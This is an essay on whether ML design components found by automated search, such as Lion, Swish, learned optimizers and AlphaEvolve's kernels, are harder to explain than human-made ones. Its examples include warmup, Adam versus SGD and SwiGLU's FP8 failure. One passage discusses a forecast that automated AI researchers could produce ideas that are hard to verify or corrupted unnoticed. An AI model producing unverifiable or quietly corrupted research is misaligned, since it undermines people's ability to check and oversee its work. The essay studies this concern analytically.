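One reply is that for decades people have trained networks they cannot read. An image classifier also has weights that nobody wrote by hand, and few people regard each new classifier as a break with human practice. On this view, Oh and colleagues used an ordinary method, gradient descent, to train an ordinary network, and the only novelty is that they used the network as a design.

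A hidden flaw in an image classifier causes it to mislabel some images, but a hidden flaw in a learning rule may affect every agent trained with it, including agents in environments that the rule's makers never considered. A learned rule is also harder to explain than SwiGLU. Researchers can see what SwiGLU computes from its formula, even if they don't know why it helps. To find out why a learned rule helps, they also have to find out what a trained network computes.

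Even so, developers used trained networks in this role before Disco57. For years, chatbot developers have used reward models, which are networks trained on human ratings, to score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model is in effect a part of the loss function that is made of weights. Because it is meant to imitate human judgement, developers can at least compare its scores with people's. The lists y and z don't imitate anything people produce, so there is no human version to compare them with.

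Learned rules qualify as different in kind from hand-written tricks in their origin and product, although other trained networks already differed from such tricks in some of the same ways. The case that they differ in their consequences is weaker. Rezk and colleagues found VeLO's weaknesses by running it, and Oh and colleagues could remove one input to their rule and measure the effect, as in any ablation. But people can no longer read the design to find a fault that no test has triggered. This is a serious loss for a component that trains other systems, because its users can't test every situation in advance.

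People also largely decide the form. Chen and colleagues got a program, Lion, because they searched over programs, and Oh and colleagues got network weights because they searched over those. Most language-model agents write code, so the recent shift towards them has moved automated search towards forms that people can read. Learned optimizers have not replaced hand-written ones for training large models. If they do, it will be because developers accepted an unreadable form to get better results.

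## Explaining a design after it has been found

People often adopt a design before they can explain it, as they did with SwiGLU. AI-found designs would look more clearly different in kind if researchers still could not explain them after having time to study them.

Explaining a design usually takes several steps. Ablation shows which parts of the design matter, but not why. Simplification removes the rest, as when Google's researchers cut Lion from 21 statements to six. A theory then connects what remains to something people already understand, such as the curvature of the loss. Finally, the theory has to make correct predictions about cases that weren't used to build it. Batch normalization's original theory failed this last test.

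### Learning-rate warmup

Warmup starts training with a very small learning rate and raises it over the early steps. Researchers introduced it in 2016 and 2017 for image networks and the Transformer, and it is now standard. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) still describe its mechanism as poorly understood.

Their own account rests on sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves. Take a single weight θ whose loss is ½hθ², where h is the sharpness. The gradient is hθ, so one step of gradient descent changes the weight to

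θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh)θ

The weight moves towards its best value, 0, only if the learning rate η is less than 2/h, where h is the sharpness. A learning rate of 0.03 multiplies the weight by −2 at every step when h = 100, so training diverges, but by 0.7 when h = 10, so training converges. If sharpness starts high and then falls, a learning rate that is safe later would be too large at the beginning.

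Zhou and colleagues trained language models of 93 million and 170 million weights with a warmup of only 16 steps. The loss spiked and then stalled near the end of the warmup, and higher learning rates produced higher spikes. Sharpness fell steeply early in training, as the account requires. The account also implies that a higher peak rate needs a proportionally longer warmup. This held for peak rates from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, and the best warmup at 2⁻⁸ was 1,024 steps. Doubling the rate again should have doubled the best warmup to 2,048 steps, but it stayed at 1,024. The account's predictions therefore hold within a range, and nobody has explained where that range ends.

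Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, link the fall in sharpness to the fall in the loss. They assume that

sharpness ≤ H₀ + H₁(L − L*)

where L* is the lowest possible loss, and H₀ and H₁ are constants. The safe learning rate is then inversely proportional to the right-hand side. Suppose H₀ is 1, H₁ is 10, and the loss falls from 10 above its minimum to 1 above it. The bound drops from 101 to 11, so the safe rate rises about ninefold, which amounts to a warmup. Alimisis and colleagues proved the bound for several simple networks and found that it roughly described language models of 70 million to 410 million weights early in training. A schedule built on it, with one setting to tune, did as well as a tuned conventional warmup.

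Other proofs appeared at about the same time. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, showed that warmup speeds up gradient descent under a similar assumption. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) uses a convergence proof to derive a warmup followed by a decay for a family of optimizers that limit the size of each step. It also turns the result into a scheduler that sets the warmup length automatically.

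Researchers disagree about whether warmup reduces the sharpness of the loss or only delays higher learning rates while sharpness falls on its own. Zhou and colleagues describe it mainly as a delay, while *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes gradually reducing sharpness as warmup's primary effect. Alimisis and colleagues saw sharpness fall even with a small, constant learning rate, so at least part of the fall doesn't need warmup.

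The 2026 study on hyperparameter transfer found another gap when it tested μP, a theory for choosing a large model's learning rate from experiments on small ones. The theory's derivation doesn't include warmup, but the length of warmup affected how well the method worked. When warmup took up only 1 to 5% of training, the results were too unstable for the method to work reliably, and they became much smoother at 10%.

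### Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent

Adam, the 2014 predecessor of AdamW, gives each weight its own step size, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for all weights. Researchers have used Adam to train transformers since 2017 because SGD usually trained them worse.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why Adam trains Transformers better than SGD. One, from 2020, was that Transformer gradients contain occasional extreme values, which Adam handles better. But in 2023 another group found that Adam still did better when every step used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness of picking examples. A 2024 theory was that the gap comes from rare words. A few words make up most of any text, and SGD learns these common words much faster than the rare ones.

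Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested these ideas under the same conditions, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. To test the theory about rare words, they trained a Transformer on the human genome, which has an alphabet of five symbols, the four main ones about equally common. SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. They also repeated an image experiment that had supported the theory. When they modernized the network and limited the size of the gradients, the gap shrank by 93%, although the images were still spread very unevenly over the classes. The theory therefore fails, because the gap can appear without rare classes and nearly disappear when they are present.

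Attention does not fully explain SGD's disadvantage relative to Adam either. When Zhang and colleagues replaced attention with a gated convolution in a language model, the disadvantage grew from about 8% to 10%. They then trained the original model with Adam on some layers and SGD on the rest, to find out which layers needed Adam.

| Layers trained with Adam | Final loss | Share of the gap closed |
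|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalization | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding, which turns words into numbers | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output head, which predicts the next word | 3.780 | 69% |
| All three of these | 3.719 | 88% |
| Every layer | 3.683 | 100% |

Tested separately, the three changes close a total of 113% of the gap, but together they close only 88%. The changes interact, so testing them one at a time doesn't show exactly how much each contributes. This problem affects any ablation, whether a person or a machine made the design.

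Changing a network's architecture can reverse which optimizer performs better. On a large image dataset, SGD beat Adam by 13% in ResNet-50, a human-designed network. Changing its normalization, activation function and convolutions gave Adam a lead of about 12%.

The most consistent pattern involved batch size, the number of examples in each training step. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) had shown that SGD can beat Adam on language models when batches are small, and noted that no earlier theory directly explained this. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage also shifted from SGD to Adam as batches grew with images, genomes and molecules, although the crossover came at very different batch sizes. In two cases they found no crossover. Adam was already ahead on the genome with one example per batch, and SGD was still ahead on ResNet-50 with 65,536.

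They also offer a mathematical model. It compares two measures of how abruptly the gradient can change, L₂ and L∞, through the ratio

r = L∞ / L₂

which lies between 1 and the number of weights, d. If r is greater than d^(1/3), the model favours a close relative of SGD at every batch size. If r is smaller, it favours a close relative of Adam, either everywhere or above some crossover. For a model with 1,000 weights, the dividing line is r = 10. Zhang and colleagues matched their experiments to these cases according to how they had turned out, so the model fits the results but hasn't yet predicted them. Nine years after the Transformer, a user who combines a new dataset with a new architecture still has to try both optimizers.

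### The theory that followed Lion

The first detailed theory of Lion, a well-known optimizer found by machine search, came much sooner. Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin posted *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023) eight months after Google's researchers published Lion. They began by pointing out that Lion had no theoretical guarantee because it came from a search.

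Their main result is that Lion minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. Lion's update rule, θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ), shows part of the reason. If θ is greater than 1/λ, then λθ is greater than 1, while sign(c) can't be less than −1, so the bracket is positive and the weight shrinks. Similarly, a weight below −1/λ increases. It is harder to show that Lion also makes progress once the weights are inside these limits. To do so, the Texas researchers constructed a quantity that combines the loss with the momentum, and proved that it never rises when the steps are very small.

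The result makes testable predictions. With λ = 10, every weight should end up between −0.1 and 0.1, and in an image network trained on CIFAR-10 this happened within about 200 steps. Increasing weight decay shouldn't raise the final training loss until the limits exclude the best solution. In another test, the loss started to rise only when λ passed about 0.56. Judged by its correct predictions, this explanation of weight decay in Lion is better than any Shazeer had for SwiGLU.

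This analysis doesn't explain why Lion beat AdamW on images but didn't improve perplexity on large language models. Chen and colleagues at Google had suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which helps a network do well on new data. As evidence, they cited an image classifier that made more errors in training with Lion than with AdamW but was 2% more accurate on new images. That result fits their idea, but it could have other causes.

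Lion may have been easy to explain because people already knew its parts. The Texas researchers describe it as a combination of sign updates, weight decay and a form of momentum that gives extra weight to the newest gradient, all of which already had their own theories. Dong, Li and Lin later proved in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) that a bound on the gradient falls with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps.

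The Texas theory was built to explain a machine's design, but it also covers optimizers that replace the sign with other functions. In 2025, Chen, Li and Liu used it in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* to help explain Muon, an optimizer that people had designed. They showed that Muon with weight decay limits how far each weight matrix can stretch its input.

### Programs and detectors that people could recognize

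Some well-known attempts to learn from machine discoveries come from outside the design of AI systems. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented FunSearch in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*. They applied it to several problems, including the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many lists of n numbers as possible, with each number 0, 1 or 2, so that no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the largest possible set has four lists, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). For n = 8, the largest known set had 496 lists, and FunSearch found one with 512.

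In FunSearch, a language model wrote a short function that gave each list a priority, and a fixed program added lists in that order whenever the rules allowed. People could read the resulting program. While studying a program for a related problem, the researchers noticed that its solution was symmetric: the positions fell into groups of three, and rotating the positions within a group left the solution unchanged. They then searched larger cases for solutions with this symmetry, which raised the known lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with n to 2.2202ⁿ. The best earlier human result was 2.2180ⁿ, and FunSearch had reached 2.2184ⁿ before the researchers noticed the symmetry.

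By reading the program, the researchers had formed a hypothesis about symmetry that worked on new cases, but they could not learn from the program why that symmetry should produce such large sets.

Physicists needed longer to understand the designs that Krenn, Drori and Adhikari describe in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). Gravitational wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser beams that have travelled different paths. The team's program adjusted simulated arrangements of lasers and mirrors to reduce noise, and many of its designs outperformed the best human plans in simulation.

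According to Ananthaswamy's article in Quanta Magazine, *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025), the AI's first designs were too complicated for people to understand. Even after cleaning them up, the researchers needed months to work out what one of them did. It sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the light reached the sensor. They eventually recognized a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. The explanation for this strange-looking design was already in the literature, and physicists also had exact equations for how light behaves in the detector.

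### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

People may also be able to learn from a machine without first putting what it has learned into words. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The study is about what a trained network computes rather than why a design choice works, so it is only indirect evidence about designs.

They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the moves it preferred from weaker alternatives. If z⁺ is the activity along a preferred line of play and z⁻ the activity along a weaker one, they looked for a list of numbers v such that

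v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for many such pairs, with as few nonzero entries in v as possible. Each v was a candidate concept. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested whether the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions. They also dropped concepts that they could describe just as well from human games.

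Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. That is encouraging, but a test of four players with no comparison group can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice with this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters also learned from examples of play, so a higher score doesn't mean they could have stated the concept or said when it would fail.

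### Comparing the delays

| Case | Source | Appeared | Later accounts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | people | 2016–2017 | partial account in 2019, convergence proofs in 2025 | how long a warmup very high learning rates need |
| Adam's lead on Transformers | people | 2017 | partial account in 2020, several others since | the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD |
| Lion | automated search | February 2023 | theory in October 2023 | why its advantage depends on the task |
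| FunSearch's programs | language model in a search | December 2023 | symmetry noted in the same paper | why the symmetry works |
| Detector designs | automated search | December 2023 (preprint) | one principle recognized after months of work | how far the principle accounts for the other designs |
| AlphaZero's concepts | trained network | December 2017 | teaching study in October 2023 | how to state the concepts in words |

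A theory of Lion appeared after eight months, while the first partial explanations of warmup and of Adam's lead took two or three years. But the theory of Lion explains only what problem the optimizer solves, which is an easier question. People knew from the start what warmup does to the learning rate, and it took them years to partly explain why this improves training. Nobody has fully explained why Lion works well in training either.

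These cases can't settle whether machine designs are harder to explain, because there are so few of them and most were chosen because somebody succeeded in explaining something. A design that nobody has explained has no delay to record in such a table. The search that produced Lion also produced the sine-based optimizer that its discoverers left in an appendix, and Lion had the advantage of being short, effective and backed by Google. The human cases may be biased the other way, since warmup and Adam are well known partly because they have puzzled people for so long.

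A better comparison would use randomly chosen designs from the same years, some by people and some by machines, and give them to researchers who don't know their origin. The researchers would study each design for the same amount of time, then predict its results on new models and datasets.

### "Alien science" and a proposal for explainable design

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that, "for now", people could still interpret what the agents in its study of automated researchers had done and why. It warned that the models' ideas could over time become much harder to verify, or corrupted in ways that people would struggle to notice, which could create an "alien science". This is a forecast rather than a finding, because the people who checked the study's own methods could still understand them. The warning also combines two problems, explaining why a strange idea works and discovering that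 a corrupted one doesn't.

van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, had proposed in November 2025 to make explanation part of the search. They work on general optimization algorithms rather than neural network training, but their field has a similar problem. Language models there can write whole algorithms, and researchers rarely find out which parts are responsible for a good result. People had already filled the field with algorithms inspired by nature, many of them poorly tested and some no better than random search.

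The proposed loop has four steps. A language model first generates and improves algorithms. Software then varies the parts and settings of those algorithms and estimates how much each contributes on different problems. Next, problems on which the same parts matter are grouped using measurable features, such as how many separate valleys the function has. Finally, researchers turn these patterns into design rules, such as which part to use on which class of problem, and give them to the language model for the next round.

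The last step comes closest to an explanation, because a design rule can fail on a new problem. Van Stein and colleagues also want researchers to link the patterns to known mechanisms and test them as falsifiable hypotheses. Their paper proposes the full loop but doesn't report a test of it. They acknowledge that current methods can't yet predict how unseen algorithms will perform, or how algorithms will perform on unseen problems. The loop could also require a lot of computation. An algorithm with 10 optional parts has 1,024 versions and one with 20 has more than a million, so the software would have to estimate most interactions from a small sample.

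### Whether explanation can keep up

Even if machine-found designs are no harder to explain than human ones, there may be too many of them. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a field adopts 10 unexplained tricks a year and explains 8. The number still unexplained after t years is

(tricks adopted per year − tricks explained per year) × t

| Scenario | Adopted per year | Explained per year | Unexplained after ten years | Share of all adopted |
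|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 10 | 8 | 20 | 20% |
| Only adoption rises tenfold | 100 | 8 | 920 | 92% |
| Both rise tenfold | 100 | 80 | 200 | 20% |

If AI speeds up only the search for designs, almost all designs in use will be unexplained within a decade. If it speeds up explanation equally, the unexplained share will stay the same, although the number of unexplained designs will still rise tenfold. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on whether AI can automate explanation as well as discovery, and whether people can trust its explanations.

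Writing explanations is the easy part to automate, because agents already attach a reason to every edit. The reasons need testing, and a worthless one can pass by luck, just as a worthless design can. Suppose a worthless explanation has an even chance of correctly predicting whether a trick will help in a new setting. It will get five settings right about once in 32 attempts, so if an agent writes 50 worthless explanations, one or two will probably pass. With 20 settings, the chance falls to about one in a million for each explanation, but the test takes at least 40 training runs, 20 with the trick and 20 without.

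Computers can do all of this without a person understanding the explanation. An explanation too long or too strange to read could still predict correctly where a trick fails, and users could rely on it much as they rely on a weather forecast. But they would have to trust whoever chose the test settings, because an explanation can pass every test and still be wrong about a situation nobody thought to include.

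## How unexplained parts accumulate from one design to the next

Researchers usually start with a model that works, keep most of its parts and change a few. If nobody has explained a part they keep, it becomes an opaque component, an unexplained design inside a larger one. This happens whether a person or a machine made the part, and most current language models contain an example that involves both.

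### From Swish to current language models

Google's automated search selected Swish in 2017. In 2020, Shazeer used Swish in a gate, called the gated version SwiGLU, and offered no explanation for why it worked. Language models adopted SwiGLU over several years. Google's PaLM (2022) and Meta's LLaMA (2023) both use it (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*). But in October 2022, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* still described GELU as the usual choice. SwiGLU did only slightly better in its comparison, averaging 42.95 against GELU's 42.79, and the researchers kept GELU for their final model because SwiGLU ran more slowly. They later traced most of the slowdown to a layer width that didn't suit the processor, and recommended SwiGLU for future models.

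By 2026 Swish had become standard. In January, the Korean company Upstage compared its new model with four others (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3) in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The only component all five share is SiLU, which is Swish with β fixed at 1. In May, *PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still called SwiGLU a prevalent choice in recent language models.

A human trick has therefore included a machine-selected curve for more than six years, although Elfwing and colleagues proposed the curve first. Upstage credits them and doesn't mention the search. Whoever deserves the credit, the developers who use the curve adopted it without a full explanation.

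Some developers inherit parts without testing them again. Upstage's account of its architecture describes ablations of the model's experts (sub-networks that each handle some of the text), width and depth, but none of its activation function. The company wanted to reduce risk by using proven designs, which is sensible with 480 processors and three months for the main training run. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another family of models, discusses this more openly. After training one model, the developers went back over many of its design decisions, including some "made implicitly rather than deliberately". In their next model, they kept many choices that they had tested well and made four notable changes.

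Other teams test more as they go. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) reports that ablations supported each of the main architectural choices in a 12-billion-weight model. The listed choices concern experts, attention and the prediction of several words at once, but not the activation function.

The original evidence for the Swish curve is weak. In Shazeer's repeated short runs, the Swish gate led the ReLU gate by only 0.009, about the same as the variation between its own runs. Researchers adopted the gate and the curve together, though the evidence mostly supports the gate.

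### Parts, pairs and combinations

Opacity can grow faster than the number of parts. A design with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, and 2ⁿ combinations if each part can be switched on or off. If each part independently has a 0.8 probability of having an explanation, the chance that they all have one is 0.8ⁿ.

| Parts | Pairs | On-off combinations | Chance that every part has an explanation |
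|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 33% |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 11% |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | 1% |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | 0.01% |

Each part would need about a 97% chance of having an explanation for there to be an even chance that all 20 do. Even if all 20 did, nobody would necessarily know how the parts affect one another.

Ablation also becomes harder as parts accumulate. Removing each of 20 parts in turn takes 21 training runs, including one for the complete design. These runs may not show the effect of parts that do the same job. If two parts both stop the numbers inside a network from growing too large, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both may ruin the training. Testing every pair would take another 190 runs.

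The table makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because most interactions are probably too small to matter. If one pair in 20 matters, a design with 20 parts has nine or ten interactions to explain instead of 190. One theory can also cover several parts. For example, explanations of both warmup and batch normalization involve the curvature of the loss.

A company can also test a whole design without explaining its parts, by training the complete model and measuring it, and then use the model if the results are good. That test covers every interaction between parts that occurs under the tested conditions, but it helps much less when somebody wants to replace a part or use the design under new conditions.

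### Technical debt in machine learning

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for the problems that quick work causes later. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, and Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied it to machine learning in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They sum up the central difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which they apply to a model's inputs, its settings, the way people select its data, and nearly any other adjustment.

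Sculley and colleagues describe several ways that unneeded parts accumulate. Under deadline pressure, engineers may test a group of inputs together, see an improvement and add them all, including some that contribute nothing. Design changes can accumulate in the same way, as when Karpathy applied all 20 of his agent's edits to a larger model at once. In other cases, a newer part makes an older one redundant, and nobody notices. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing with one input left out at a time.

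Corrections are harder to undo. Suppose a model's predictions are always 2 too high, and an engineer adds a second model that learns to subtract 2. If somebody later fixes the first model, the combined prediction will be 2 too low. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one part makes the whole system worse.

Sculley and colleagues write from experience with working systems and don't measure how often these problems occur. "Changing Anything Changes Everything" is also too strong if taken literally. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Adam and SGD, the changes interacted, but their separate effects still gave a rough idea of their combined effect.

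### SwiGLU with eight-bit numbers

SwiGLU later turned out to depend on another part of the training setup, the format in which the computer stores numbers. Many developers train language models in BF16, which uses 16 bits for each number. FP8 uses eight, so training is faster, but the format covers a much narrower range of values. Earlier researchers had trained language models in FP8 on up to 100 billion tokens. When Fishman and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights in FP8 on more tokens, its loss rose sharply after about 200 billion. This did not happen when they trained the same model in BF16.

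They traced the failure to SwiGLU. One unit of the layer computes

(w₁ · x) × Swish(w₂ · x)

where w₁ and w₂ are two lists of weights. If both sums equal 100, the output is about 10,000, while ReLU would turn 100 into 100. Early in training, the two lists have little in common, so both sums are seldom large at once. Weight decay gradually changes this, because for a given penalty on large weights, the two lists produce the largest product when they point in the same direction. Fishman and colleagues proved that, for units with large enough inputs, training settles only where w₁ and w₂ are equal or exact opposites. In their run, the match between the lists in one problem unit rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens. The unit then produced occasional huge values. The training program chose its scale for FP8 from the sizes of earlier numbers, so it wasn't prepared for them.

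An ablation supported this account. When the researchers stored only SwiGLU's output in BF16 and left the rest in FP8, training stayed stable, which ruled out attention and normalization as the cause. They then designed a version that rescales each unit's output before rounding it and reverses the rescaling afterwards. This version trained stably and about 34% faster than BF16, and it scored about as well on the tests they ran. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cautions that the method may not be equivalent to BF16 training and may be stable enough only for these experiments.

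Shazeer could not have found this fault in 2020. His longest runs processed about 42 billion tokens, around a fifth of the number needed for the fault to appear, and the FP8 formats did not become a standard until 2022.

*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) later reported that other gates and normalization placed before a layer also amplify extreme values. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that SwiGLU's two lists of weights lined up more closely in a model with standard attention than in one with a form of linear attention, which passes smaller numbers to the next layer. The risk from SwiGLU's one-line formula therefore depends on the number format, the weight decay, the length of training and the kind of attention used with it.

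Researchers have responded with further modifications. One, which appeared with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, cuts off values above a limit. Jiang and colleagues, who work at Ant Group, found that this only delayed the sudden jumps in loss in their FP8 training. Their replacement, PowLU, grows more slowly. When both of its inputs are a positive number x, it gives

x · x^(m / (√x + 1)) · σ(x)

With m = 3 and x = 100, PowLU gives about 350, compared with SwiGLU's 10,000. In a model with 7.9 billion weights, PowLU had the best score on 13 of 17 benchmarks, although many of the differences were small. The mathematical analysis allows any m between 0 and 10, and its designers use 3. So the fix for one partly understood part added a number that theory doesn't determine.

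The FP8 failure now has a better explanation than SwiGLU's success, because Fishman and colleagues can say which conditions lead to trouble.

### The wheel experiment

People also use many older technologies without knowing why they work. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of manioc, a root that people prepare in several steps without understanding the causal reason for each. It argues that copying without reasons can succeed while the situation stays the same. When materials or conditions change, people often need to know why a technique worked before they can adapt it. The move from BF16 to FP8 was such a change for SwiGLU.

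In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether people can keep improving a device without understanding it better. The device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled one metre down a sloping track. Each spoke carried a weight that could be set in 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how far the weights were from the centre and where the wheel's balance point lay.

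The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster and passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres per hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap. But the quiz showed no gain in understanding, with an average score of 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

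In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels did not improve faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both of the factors that matter. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, and they tried a narrower range of wheels. A partly correct explanation can therefore keep people from discovering what it omits.

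Other researchers soon questioned the quiz. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a group in Lyon, points out that students could answer "no difference", which was never correct. A student guessing evenly among the three answers would average 3.3 right instead of 5, so the extra option might have hidden some understanding. The Lyon group built a similar wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding improved along with speed.

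A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they report that the wheels again got faster. Quiz scores rose slightly but were unrelated to speed. People's written theories, however, improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the quiz tested the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels rather than comparing them. But some of the improvement in the theories may have come from copying good wording, since everyone after the first person in a chain had read an earlier theory.

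In all three experiments, wheels improved over generations. Whether understanding also improved depends on how researchers measure it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review from November 2024, still cites the original experiment as evidence that improvements can accumulate without accurate understanding. The stronger claim, that people learn nothing about how the device works, has not held up well.

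The psychologist Olivier Morin made a similar point when the original study appeared. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he said that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". The students had avoided arrangements that would reduce both the wheel's acceleration and its speed.

The experiment shows that people also accumulate improvements they can't fully explain, even in a device with only two important properties. Language models have far more, so the gap between how well a design performs and how well people understand it could be wider. But engineers have years to study a design instead of five attempts, and they can run experiments solely to explain it.

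### What made human accumulation easier to check

SwiGLU's history suggests that people could tolerate unexplained components because these changed slowly, many laboratories used the same ones, and outsiders retested them.

The slow pace of replacement gave faults time to appear. Fishman and colleagues described SwiGLU's problem with FP8 four years after Shazeer introduced SwiGLU, when developers were still using it in new models. If developers had switched to a new activation function every few months, each one might have had a different fault, and they might not have trained with any of them long enough to find it.

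Sharing parts reduces the work of explaining them. If 100 laboratories each used ten parts of their own, such as activation functions and optimizers, researchers would have 1,000 parts to explain. If they all used the same ten, researchers would have only ten to explain, and each explanation or repair would help every laboratory. But a hidden fault in a shared part would also affect them all.

Outside tests have also continued. The researchers who compared SwiGLU with GELU in 2022 had no part in inventing SwiGLU. In August 2026, *Training nGPT* re-examined an earlier design's choice of SwiGLU by comparing it with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion weights. The gap between their training losses grew to 1%, so a test on small models alone would have understated how much the choice matters. SwiGLU also ran up to 5% slower.

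Such tests are possible only if developers publish enough detail. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers released the weights, training settings, data mixtures and training code, so another group could change one part and train the model again. When a company releases only the weights, as many do, outsiders can run the model and measure what it does, but they can't repeat the original training with one part removed.

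A company that uses automated search can still use all of these safeguards. It could publish the parts its search finds, keep them for several years, and let other groups test them. But replacing a part as soon as the search finds a better one gives the company a stronger model sooner, and keeping the part secret stops competitors from using it. A company that does both will have to find the faults in its parts by itself, in less time.

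## What changes when AI systems build on AI-made parts

SwiGLU spread without an explanation, but at each company a person decided to put it in the next model. If an AI system designs the next model, no person has to make that decision. One agent can take a part that another agent made, test a changed version and keep it if the score improves, without anyone having to know what the part does. This lack of understanding can compound over a long chain of parts that nobody has looked at, even if no single machine-made part is stranger than a human one.

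### What people had to know to reuse a part

The record suggests that human designers needed to understand very little about a part before they reused it. Upstage adopted the SiLU curve without reporting a test of it, and the developers of the Laguna models later found that they had made some choices without really deciding on them. An engineer can switch optimizers by changing one name in a training script.

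Most people who built on an unexplained part knew what it computed, or could look it up in a few minutes. Knowing this didn't explain why the part worked, but it helped when something broke. Fishman and colleagues could trace the failure of eight-bit training to SwiGLU partly because its formula shows that it multiplies two sums, which can both be large.

When people reused a part, they also had a chance to notice its faults. Suppose, for illustration, that each team that adopts a part has a 20% chance of spotting a hidden fault. After five adoptions, there is a 33% chance that nobody has spotted it, and after ten, an 11% chance. If nobody looks, the chance stays at 100%. AI agents read code too, so automation needn't reduce the chance of spotting a fault to zero, but an AI designer may overlook the same faults as the AI that made the part.

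### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the 48-product matrix scheme, runs on Gemini models, and Google has used it to improve code that trains Gemini. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* describes a kernel that multiplies matrices after cutting them into smaller blocks. The best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule, using the kernel's measured running time as the score. Google collected matrix shapes from real use, used half of them for the search, and tested the new rule on the other half.

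With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel therefore takes up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. If every further round of such work also saved 1%, Gemini's training time would halve after 69 rounds.

The engineers' time saved may matter more for the pace of research. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve replaced several months of work on the kernel with days of automated experiments, but according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that work had taken weeks.

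In another case, with a longer chain of machine-made parts, AlphaEvolve worked on FlashAttention, a fast routine for computing attention. A compiler, the program that translates human-written code into instructions for a chip, had already turned the routine into a form that people read for debugging but don't normally edit. AlphaEvolve edited that form directly and made the routine 32% faster. The evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

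For decades, people have relied on compiler output that nobody reads. They can do so because the original program defines exactly what the output should compute. The same is true of chip design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, describes the system as a regular tool in that work. In it, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips. Such a circuit is a small risk if engineers can verify that it gives the right answer for every input. A new activation function has no such definition of a correct answer, so an agent that builds on one inherits any flaws the tests missed.

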